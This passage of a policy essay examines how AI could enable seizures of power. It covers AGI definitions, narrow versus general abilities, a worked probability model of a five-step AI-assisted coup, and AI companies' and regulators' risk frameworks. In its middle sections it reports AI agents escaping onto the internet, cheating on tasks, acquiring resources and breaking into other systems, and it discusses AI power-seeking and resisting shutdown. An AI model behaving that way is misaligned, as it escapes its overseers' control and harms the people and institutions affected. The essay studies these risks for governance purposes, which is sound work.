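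They recommend testing AI and its rules in an enormous number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on them.

Other measures would limit what the heads of AI companies can do. Different teams would control different stages of development. Independent auditors with access to the training data and code would look for secret loyalties. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so people could later check whether anyone had altered it. Davidson and colleagues want these protections to withstand the company's most senior executives, who are usually in charge of its security.

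Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers. That won't help if all the suppliers use the same company's AI to design their products, so the underlying AI has to come from several companies too. Davidson and colleagues would also share powerful AI with legislators, auditors and employees, and make strategic advice public where possible. They accept that some abilities, such as weapons design, are too dangerous to release widely, but they want several government bodies to oversee those abilities.

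A leader determined to seize power might remove many of these measures. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that a leader who never gets an easy opportunity may never attempt a takeover. They give the example of a supplier's terms of service, which a government can't change by itself. The US government's dispute with Anthropic has since shown that this protection is limited, because a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can turn to another.

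Companies and governments have not agreed on anything close to the full list. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A board may restrain a chief executive, but it won't protect the public from a plot it supports.

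### A 23% chance of rule by a few?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, which appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future (nonplus, 2026, version posted on the online forum LessWrong). The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, which here means making AI reliably do what the people controlling it intend.

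Anyone who doubts either assumption should use a lower figure for this outcome. Suppose the chance of superintelligence this century is 70%, and the chance of solving alignment, if it arrives, is 50%. The chance of reaching such a takeover with both conditions met is then

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.08, or 8%.

The 70% and 50% are only examples. Failure to solve alignment would bring other dangers, including AI that seizes power for itself.

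Presidents, prime ministers and dictators are involved in more than half of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader allying with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company account for about 8 percentage points. nonplus thinks those are less likely because a company would have to overcome its government, which could see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

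The estimate is of limited use for judging how likely a given democracy is to fall. An autocracy could overtake the democracies without a coup, because its ruler would already be in power. A country could also lose its democracy to a ruling party of thousands, a group far larger than the 25-person limit.

The figures are also largely guesses, as nonplus makes clear. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. They are more useful for comparing routes to a takeover than for deciding whether the total is 23% or 10%. The comparison does support one of Davidson and colleagues' main worries, that safeguards aimed only at company executives would miss the people who already command armies.

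### What AGI means in two other arguments

Some scholars see AGI as central to the threat but don't describe a coup. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023), by a philosopher and a former White House adviser, defines AGI as a computer system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. Lazar and Pascal fear that people would hand power to it voluntarily, which they call "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". If AGI were better than most people at every cognitive task, it would also be better at designing and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools and workplaces might use it first, followed by the agencies that run health care, policing and elections. People would then be tempted to let it decide which tasks to pursue and finally what society's priorities should be.

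Generality matters to this argument because a program that only forecasts traffic can't set national priorities, while a system that can do anything could be considered for any office. But the argument requires more ability than the definition does. A person of median ability in everything would be a poor judge or central banker, because people in those jobs have years of training. AI would have to outperform these officials, or at least seem to, before it became tempting to hand over their work. In this respect, Lazar and Pascal's argument needs something close to Davidson and colleagues' standard.

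They don't think human supervision would prevent the slide. They write that decades of research on automation show that people do badly when they must step in at critical moments in work a machine is doing. A government could keep the power to overrule AGI but rarely use it.

Lazar and Pascal also object to how AGI is being developed, whether or not it would be dangerous once it existed. They argue that a few companies are making a choice that will affect everyone, and that asking people for suggestions doesn't give them control. They want citizens to decide whether to build AGI at all, and point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. If citizens chose to go ahead, they think a publicly funded project should develop AGI alongside the private ones.

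*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) uses AGI to mean a great increase in what both governments and private groups can do. It builds on the "narrow corridor", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive only while the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. If AGI strengthens surveillance and control too much, the result is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain. If it empowers private groups instead, the state may lose its authority and become an "absent Leviathan".

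The paper traces these changes through individual decisions by officials, the structure of government agencies, and how citizens make their wishes known. Much of this could begin without AGI, as face recognition and Robodebt did. AGI would add scale, because it could take over every official's judgment at once. Which way a society would fall depends on who gets the AI, and the two dangers call for conflicting remedies. Sharing powerful AI widely, as Davidson and colleagues often recommend, makes a coup harder but could bring the absent Leviathan closer. They accept this trade-off and would limit the most dangerous abilities to several trusted bodies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* likewise favors government institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight.

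### Would governments adopt the machines in time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption and institutions limit how fast AI changes society, however quickly its abilities improve. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. By the same reasoning, an AI capable of commanding an army would have little effect until an army gave it that role.

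Slow adoption of AI would protect against some routes to power more than others. Robots that are obedient, secretly loyal or hackable threaten a government only after the military has deployed them in large numbers. If that happened slowly, generals, legislators and courts would have years to notice problems. A secret build-up doesn't need the army's cooperation, but the need for land, factories and electricity would slow it down. A politician can ask an AI for strategic advice without anyone's permission, however, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against that route.

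AI might also speed up its own adoption. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* points out that companies adopt computers slowly because they need technicians, security experts and special software. AGI could do all that work itself, starting the day after a customer signed the contract, and could even plan how to train the human staff. The post treats regulation as a very strong counterargument.

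But regulation restrains a government only while the government respects it. A president who wanted loyal machines could waive the rules, perhaps by citing an emergency or a foreign rival. Some governments already say they want to adopt AI quickly. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Neither statement shows that AI can do the work.

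Officials can also resist. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases to catch corrupt officials, and flagged 8,700 of them. It worked well enough to alarm the bureaucrats it monitored, and their pressure led local governments to begin abandoning it in 2019. Their resistance is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though it also suggests why a ruler might want to replace the bureaucrats first.

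### What has changed since April 2025

AI has come much closer to Davidson and colleagues' standard in some skills than in others, and has reached or passed the level of leading experts in hacking and one form of persuasion. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who oppose building superintelligence, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that in the year to September 2026 agents learned to automate software tasks that take hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos could hack as well as a national government. AI has also out-argued champion debaters in text conversations.

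There is less sign of this in running a government or planning a seizure of power, where tests are hard to design and results are slow to appear. AI research is the ability that matters most to the argument, because AI that can do it could help develop the other abilities. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, AI could catch up in the remaining skills faster than its uneven record suggests.

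Plotters also had a reason to hesitate in the same period. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how agents inside OpenAI got onto the internet in the spring of 2026, coordinated in large groups to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and broke into another company's systems in July. Görgen adds that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, the SEC, without the company noticing at the time. A plotter might be interested in agents this capable but could not rely on them to obey. Davidson and colleagues expect people to be less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned AI. AI that only seemed obedient would be more dangerous, because a coup could succeed and the AI could then take power from the people who had used it.

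## Could a few strong abilities be enough without general intelligence?

An AI that excelled at hacking and persuasion but couldn't run a ministry would not count as AGI under most definitions. It could still be dangerous if taking power depends mainly on a few abilities and it has them. Several writers have defended versions of this idea, though they disagree about which abilities matter and whether one AI must have them all.

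### From six superpowers to crucial capabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known list in *Superintelligence* (2014). His account of how a superintelligence could take over the world relies on just six abilities:

- **Intelligence amplification:** improving AI systems, including itself
- **Strategizing:** reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition
- **Social manipulation:** for example, recruiting human supporters
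- **Hacking:** stealing money and computing power, or seizing control of machines
- **Technology research:** including the design of weapons
- **Economic productivity:** earning money to spend on everything else

An AI that is far better than humans at one of these has what Bostrom calls a "superpower", which it might use to get others. For instance, an AI that could improve AI could give itself the other five. In *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, an online reading group's discussion of the list, one member suggests that an AI that is superb at manipulation could instead get human researchers to improve it, and that hacking could raise funds. Another worries that people might not manage to stop an AI in time if it excelled only at finance or war but worked inside a hedge fund or an army.

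Bostrom left open whether an AI could have some of these superpowers for long without acquiring the rest. AI systems have since become better at hacking and persuasion than at strategy, but so recently that nobody knows how long the gap will last.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. People worry about a superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects that there are more. This is also a reply to critics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions, since a dangerous AI would have to surpass people only on the dimensions that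 matter.

How good the AI must be at a crucial capability depends on the defenses it faces. The same skill at making biological weapons is more dangerous in a world that is bad at stopping epidemics. Sotala adds that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal. Similarly, a chatbot campaign that moves a few thousand votes can change the outcome of an election only when the result is close.

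Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Sotala adds a lower level, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously harm people worldwide and kill at least ten million. An AI that destroyed much of humanity and itself in one attack would have had a major strategic advantage without ever dominating the world.

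An ability can be enough to end a democracy long before it is enough to threaten the world. The attacker has to overpower or outwit the institutions of only one country, and is often an insider whom many officials already obey. President Yoon's plan in Seoul, for example, depended on keeping enough lawmakers out of one building for one night.

Sotala's examples still mostly assume some kind of AGI. He describes the dangerous system as a "dumb" AGI, not a narrow program. In one scenario, companies and governments hand over their work to narrow AI until they depend on it, and upgrades then give some of the systems general intelligence. In another, Google follows an AI strategist's advice and becomes the dominant world power. A strategist that good would need to understand business, law and people. Sotala makes a strong case that a dangerous AI could be bad at many things, but he doesn't show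 that it could be narrow.

### Carlsmith's alternative to "AGI"

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids defining the threat in terms of AGI, partly because people use the term to mean so many things. Sometimes, he writes, it means "you know, the big AI thing; real AI; the special sauce". He also thinks that contrasting AGI with narrow AI confuses what a system can do with what it can learn to do. One system might do a hundred jobs but be unable to learn another, while a second does only one job but could learn the rest in a week.

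Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looks instead for three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** The system makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
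- **Strategic awareness.** The system's model of the world is good enough to predict the results of gaining and keeping power. It could work out what would happen if it got more computing power, or tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a person could.

The table applies these definitions to four systems. The judgments of AlphaGo's planning and awareness are Carlsmith's own.

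| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No, because skill at Go brings little power | Yes | No |
| Police face recognition | Only in identifying people | No | No |
| Guidance software in an attack drone | Only in reaching a target | A little, if it plans a route | No |
| Claude Mythos | Yes, in hacking | Yes, in multi-stage attacks | It probably has the knowledge, but may not use it in its plans |

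Carlsmith requires all three properties because he is asking how AI could take power from humanity against its will. An AI with all three might try to stop people from containing it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He deliberately set the capability bar low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening. He doubts that any single level of capability separates all dangerous AIs from all harmless ones.

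Carlsmith doesn't require the AI to be good at everything, but strategic awareness still requires some breadth. To predict what would happen if it resisted a shutdown, an AI needs information about its operators, their computers and the wider world. AlphaGo models only a Go board. Large language models are trained on text about all these subjects, so a system can now have very broad knowledge but uneven abilities.

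### When people supply the planning

The online essay *Catastrophe without agency* argues that AI could be catastrophic with advanced capability alone, because a human plotter already knows how to plan and what power is good for. It adapts Bostrom's story about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Here the AI is a "planning zombie", superb at carrying out tasks but unable to plan strategically or understand its situation. A person who wants power gives it step-by-step instructions, makes the decisions that need judgment, hides what the AI is doing and uses it more widely as the plan succeeds.

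The essay's real-world example is Stuxnet, the cyberweapon the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning, and the program did the damage. Kokotajlo describes a similar division of work, in which an AI coaches a human persuader. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* likewise argues that AI that does exactly what people ask is more dangerous than AI that thinks for itself.

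One objection is that the person and the AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the essay hasn't really changed his argument. The essay answers that it still matters whether the person or the AI does the planning. Laws and police can deter a human planner, whereas preventing an AI from forming dangerous plans is a technical problem. People who direct an AI also leave traces, such as messages and money transfers. And one person can direct only so many systems at once, a limit that doesn't apply to AI that directs itself.

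Skeptics can also say that every powerful technology is dangerous in the wrong hands. According to the essay, AI is unusual because one system can help with many different tasks, copying it costs almost nothing, and it keeps improving. The essay acknowledges that self-directed AI may be worse in the long run, but argues that human-directed AI could arrive sooner.

It also seems doubtful that researchers who learned to align self-directed AI would solve the supposedly easier problem of misuse along the way. The essay rejects this idea mainly because the solution might come too late. A more basic difficulty is that if alignment means making AI reliably do what its operator wants, a perfectly aligned AI would obey a plotter who operates it.

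The essay shows that dangerous AI doesn't need goals of its own, but this doesn't show that it can be narrow. In the essay's main scenario, an intelligence agency has an AI that excels at cyber operations, social manipulation and strategic analysis. The essay calls such a system an "omni-purpose instrument". People carried out many earlier coups without AI, so they can supply the planning themselves. The important question is how many people still have to help carry out the coup.

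### A plan with five steps

Suppose a plot has five steps, all of which must succeed. The plotters have to locate the officials who would resist, break into a military network, cut those officials' communications, convince the public that the coup has won, and bargain with the garrison commanders who are still undecided. If an AI has a 95% chance of success at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is

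0.95^5 = 0.77, or 77%.

Now suppose that the AI is poor at bargaining and has only a 30% chance of success there. The chance for the whole plan falls to

0.95^4 × 0.30 = 0.24, or 24%.

If a person with a 90% chance of success does the bargaining instead, the figure rises to 73%, so one capable human almost makes up for the AI's weakness. The table adds two variations.

| Who does the bargaining | Chance that the bargaining works | Chance that the whole plan works |
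|---|---|---|
| An AI as good at this as at the other steps | 95% | 77% |
| A weak AI, with one attempt | 30% | 24% |
| A weak AI, with ten independent attempts | 97% | 79% |
| A person | 90% | 73% |
| A person with a 5% chance of exposing the plot first | 86% | 70% |

Improving the AI where it is already strong would make little difference. If its hacking success rate rose from 95% to 99%, the plan with one weak step would have a 25% chance of success instead of 24%. Most of the danger therefore comes from fixing the weak step, with either a better model or a human partner.

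An AI that is weak at hacking can make up for it with repeated attempts. The ten-attempt row is unrealistic for bargaining, though, because a commander who hears one clumsy offer will probably report it. Uneven ability therefore limits an AI less when its plan is mostly technical work.

The steps in a real plot also affect one another. A convincing broadcast makes the bargaining easier, and a failed break-in may warn everyone at once. Plotters who don't need every step, or who can use several routes, have a better chance than in this example.

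### What a state could do with narrow AI

An AI has less to do when the human organization using it can contribute more. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers totalitarianism one of the main dangers that would remain if advanced AI had no general intelligence and didn't act as an agent. As AI takes over more of the work of keeping control, a smaller group can hold power, and in the extreme case a single dictator could rule the world. A dictator whom nobody had a realistic chance of overthrowing could behave much worse than most dictators do now.

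Ngo is less worried about economic inequality by itself, as long as poor people keep their political power. He notes that people with little power have often gained rights because those in power came to see their treatment as wrong. Britain, for example, ended the slave trade even though doing so was very expensive. This challenges Kulveit and colleagues' view that citizens' rights depend heavily on the state's need for their work. But moral pressure works best where people can speak and organize, and a government with enough surveillance might prevent that.

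He also argues that narrow AI could become good at manipulation because developers can collect plenty of feedback from people, an AI can influence one person without understanding the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. He distinguishes propaganda aimed at the public from "mind-hacking", in which an AI targets a particular politician. He expects elites to act quickly against mind-hacking because they would be its most valuable targets. Propaganda would be weaker but harder to stop, and it could create the anger and division that a would-be dictator uses to justify extreme measures.

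The persuasion experiments support Ngo's point about feedback, but all the successful persuaders were general-purpose language models. Ngo also found that some scenarios only seem to involve narrow AI. He removed a section on Paul Christiano's story of slow catastrophe after Christiano told him the story wasn't meant to be about narrow, non-agentic AI.

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues that a nuclear power could use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks no single program would be enough, and that an intelligence agency would combine tools for surveillance, codebreaking, weapons design and war planning with the money, staff and weapons it already has. He expects the advantage to last no more than about a year.

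Turchin's historical model is the bombe, the machine that Alan Turing designed to help break Germany's Enigma code during the Second World War. Codebreaking was its only use, but it let the Allies read secret messages. They could also infer that the Germans had no such machine, because otherwise the Germans would have switched to stronger codes. Turchin thinks a state needs to know that its rivals lack an equivalent capability before it will risk a takeover. The United States didn't know this in the late 1940s, because the Soviet Union hinted that it had the secret of the atomic bomb, which left the Americans unsure how far ahead they were.

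Turchin describes a plan for preventing a hostile superintelligence in which the leading state takes over the world, sets up a global "AI police" and bans dangerous AI research. He says a coldly rational state might do this, but that he doesn't recommend it. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and corrupt officials could use the system for their own benefit.

Some of his reasoning has not held up. He relied on discredited claims about Cambridge Analytica. He also hoped that AI might plan a nuclear war the way it plays Go, although he admitted that a perfect model of the world is unlikely without AGI. He expected secret agencies to stay ahead of private companies, as they once had in cryptography, but by 2026 the US military was getting some of its most capable AI from companies such as Anthropic.

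His argument is more convincing for one country than for the whole world. An intelligence agency that turned against its own democracy wouldn't have to defeat another nuclear power. It would already have access to much of the data it needed, and narrow AI could help it use that data with fewer analysts. But the money, weapons and legal authority that make up for the AI's limits all involve people who could expose the plan.

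### Is a set of specialists still narrow?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions the assumption that very capable AI must be a single general agent. He describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking another service's work. Some would develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general system could, but none would need broad goals or a plan for the world.

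Carlsmith accepts that much of the economy could work this way. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require strategic awareness, specialists often do better work than generalists, and developers may avoid building planners because of the risk. But he doesn't think dividing the work settles whether AI is dangerous. By his definition, one AI system can consist of many smaller ones if together they almost fully automate the tasks that bring power. He also thinks a collection of programs could amount to a planner even if none of them plans by itself.

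Whether a collection of specialized programs is still narrow depends partly on what happens when it meets a task that none of them can do. An interior ministry might have separate programs for matching faces, translating messages, mapping personal contacts and scheduling patrols. Suppose protesters then start communicating through song requests on the radio, which none of the programs can interpret. If an official notices the problem and orders a new program, people are supplying the general intelligence. If the software detects the problem, builds what it needs and puts it to use, the collection as a whole is general, even if each program is limited.

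Carlsmith's distinction between performing tasks and learning them explains how a fixed set of a thousand programs differs from a set that can extend itself. Both can perform many tasks, but only the second can learn new ones. Drexler's collection includes services that develop other services, so it is more an alternative to a single general agent than to general ability.

This matters a good deal for safety. A legislature could divide the ministry's programs among several agencies, and each agency could refuse to share its data. With one general-purpose model, the same supplier may provide all the functions. Since 2019, developers have mostly moved toward building general-purpose models and giving copies of them limited jobs. A copy used only for translation may still be able to hack, and all the copies may share a flaw or a hidden loyalty, even though they can look like Drexler's collection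 of services from the outside.

### AI acting for itself

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) considers a violent takeover by an AI acting for itself improbable. The AI would have to want power and be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. Steckler grants that each obstacle could be overcome but argues that overcoming all of them is unlikely. The same arithmetic applies to the five-step plot, but a world takeover has many more steps.

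As a company commander in the US Army, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and power grid. Armies also replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the American nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. But his evidence comes from the world's most powerful military, and an AI would face fewer obstacles in a small country whose forces were mostly networked drones.

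Most accounts of AI takeover assume that an AI would wait until it had a reasonable chance of winning. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that an AI with uneven abilities might not wait. It could be excellent at tasks with clear tests of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. It could then carry out dangerous steps of a plan that has no plausible chance of success.

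Taylor suggests that AI could come to seek power even when power doesn't serve another goal. A model learns to imitate many characters from its training data, and later training might bring out an ambitious one. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns rewards, could also make seeking power a habit.

An attempt to take power can do harm even if it has no chance of succeeding. Suppose that in the five-step plot, the AI has a 95% chance of completing each of the first four steps and no chance of completing the fifth. It never takes power, but in 81% of attempts it completes the first four steps. By then it has broken into a military network and cut off officials, and people may believe that the government has fallen. Similarly, an AI that altered voter records could give a losing president an excuse to cancel the election, even if the AI had no prospect of ruling.

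Taylor expects this danger to arrive before AI that seeks power competently. The remedy he emphasizes is "option control", which means limiting what an AI can do, because an AI with poor judgment cannot be relied on to see that an attempt would fail.

Sotala describes AIs that attack too early for a different reason. Suppose that several AIs each hope to take over and suspect that the others are stronger. One of them may attack even if it sees only a slim chance of winning, because that chance would shrink if it waited. These AIs understand their odds, so better judgment wouldn't prevent the attack.

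The incidents of 2026 give some support to the idea that AI can take serious steps without a workable plan for power. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI's runaway agents debated with one another and chose leaders, and that AI manipulated people in a similar incident at Anthropic. The OpenAI agents broke into another company even though they were nowhere near real political power.

How often AI would seek power is also uncertain. Many researchers rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI pursuing almost any goal would tend to seek it. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that the idea has no clear definition and is a poor guide to how AI behaves. If Arepo is right, the objection weakens the case that capable AI would seek power by default, but it has less effect on Taylor's argument, which concerns AI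 that seeks power out of habit.

### Opponents who change the game

The best argument that an attacker needs broad abilities is that political opponents respond. A list of crucial capabilities covers what the attacker needs if everyone else behaves as expected, but once the attack begins, defenders will try to move the contest to whatever the attacker does badly.

Suppose that ten different abilities could turn out to decide a struggle for power. A specialist AI has a 95% chance of success in nine of them and a 30% chance in the tenth. An all-rounder has a 70% chance in every one. If luck determines which ability matters, the specialist does better on average:

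0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

But if the opponents can choose, they choose the tenth, where the specialist's chance is only 30% and the all-rounder's is still 70%. In this example, the specialist is the better choice only if its opponents find the weak spot less than about a third of the time.

Real opponents do find such openings, as Seoul's lawmakers did by climbing walls and China's protesters did with blank paper. *Power seeking* allows for such surprises by defining an agent as more powerful than another if it still has ways to reach its goal when something unexpected happens. By this definition, money is useful because its owner can change plans, and an AI that can carry out only one plan has very little power, however well it carries out that plan.

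Being able to respond to an opponent is not enough. AlphaGo responded to its opponents and beat the best Go players, but the rules of Go fixed which moves they could make. In politics, people can break the rules, argue about what they mean, or call a general strike. An attacker therefore needs to understand moves that nobody prepared it for.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI reaches human-level generality, it will likely soon surpass people in everything, including military ability. It notes that Go programs went from never beating a human professional to never losing to one in about a year. Progress that fast could make any gap in an AI's abilities short-lived. But Go programs are narrow, and their quick mastery of one game doesn't show how quickly AI could overcome all the ways a society might resist.

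The faster an attack succeeds, the narrower the range of abilities the attacker needs. Opponents may take days to notice the attacker's weak spot, agree on a response and carry it out. An attack that achieves its aim in an hour leaves them little chance to do this, so narrow systems are most dangerous in sudden attacks. They are least likely to be enough for holding power afterward, when strikes, lawsuits, foreign sanctions and defections each require a different response. An AI acting alone would have to keep finding those responses to stay in power. A human plotter can leave some of them to ministers and generals, but then needs their loyalty.

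## How do governments and AI companies use the narrow–general distinction?

Officials and AI companies can't examine every program that might help someone undermine a democracy, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine. Some rules apply to AI because it is general. Others apply because it has a dangerous ability, such as hacking, or because someone uses it for a particular purpose, such as influencing an election. An aspiring autocrat could use both a face-recognition program and a large language model, but few rules cover both.

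### Rules based on generality

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. The declaration mainly concerns highly capable general-purpose models, but it also covers "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" if it matches the most advanced models. For example, it would cover a program that could only hack but did so as well as the best language models.

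Governments at the summit also commissioned a series of scientific reports, but these left out the narrow systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarizes the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. That scope includes chatbots that persuade voters and models that find software flaws, but excludes single-purpose face recognition, drone guidance and the programs that rank social media feeds. The limit keeps the report manageable, but officials who rely on it for an overview of AI's dangers will miss many of the tools that states already use to control people.

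The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses generality to determine which models need the closest attention. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The lawmakers counted harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks.

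Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, and nobody has to agree on which tasks a general system should be able to do. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses it, with a threshold of 10^26 calculations. For persuasion, however, it is a poor guide. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of text. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the persuasion experiments, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to

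6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23.

Training Llama 3.1 8B took about one-fourteenth of the computing power set as the EU's threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rises by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a model exactly at the threshold would be only about 1.8 points more persuasive than Llama 3.1 8B. Later training can make a bigger difference. The threshold is probably a better guide to hacking ability, which grew out of the general coding skill of the largest models.

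### Rules based on ability

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

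The threshold affected OpenAI's work even before the company was sure that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown that summer to early evidence about Astra and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and isolated its research systems more strictly, without needing to decide whether Astra was AGI.

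Persuasion has never had a comparable effect. In December 2023, OpenAI listed it as one of four risk categories to track, and its policy then was not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and listed three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Fortune (2025) reports that some safety experts praised the framework's clearer categories, while others, including a former OpenAI employee, were worried about the changes.

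According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks this way and would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

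The last condition, that the harm be irreversible, is hard to apply to democracy. Voters can reverse the result of a manipulated election at the next one, unless the winner has weakened the courts and the press by then. Whether the harm is irreversible depends on what politicians do later, which no test of a model can predict.

Regulation then returned manipulation to the list of risks that companies assess. The EU's *Code of Practice*, whose stated aims include protecting democracy, gives companies a way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code covers manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as of large populations, so it would apply to an AI that manipulated a few generals. METR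 (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template based mainly on the Code, but says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European and Californian rules. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes election interference and campaigns that "undermine democratic processes". The framework sets three tiers of ability for hacking, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because an influence campaign may be visible only as a pattern across many accounts. But a company can't monitor copies of a model that run on somebody else's computers, and it may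 be unwilling to report a campaign it runs itself.

Google DeepMind added manipulation voluntarily. Google DeepMind (2024) began with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a manipulation threshold that September, and a company representative told Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that new tests for it included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how such a test works:

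1. Researchers recruit people and measure their attitudes.
2. They randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI, to an AI with explicit instructions to steer them, or to an AI without such explicit instructions.
3. They measure attitudes again, observe what people do, and explain the experiment to them.

The researchers can then separate how well a model manipulates people from how readily it tries. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the threshold itself more vaguely, as the point where a model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations and would be likely to cause severe harm. The framework doesn't specify how large the change must be, so outsiders can't tell whether an AI that beats champion debaters meets the threshold.

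Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of a highly persuasive model, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This is reasonable for ordinary propaganda, whose measured effects mostly fade within months, but less so for a coup, in which people may need to believe a false report for only one night. Google may also judge the added risk of a release to be low if similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. Since small open models can be quite persuasive, this exception could be used to justify releasing many stronger ones.

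Anthropic has treated manipulation much as OpenAI has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set no threshold for persuasion because the company believed the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework that covers harmful manipulation, partly to satisfy California's law. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy that sets out what Anthropic considers best practice, still has no such threshold.

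So both companies now address manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators, but not in the lists of dangerous abilities at the center of their own policies. Usually, company policies influence regulation instead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the EU.

### Is there a threshold for seizing power?

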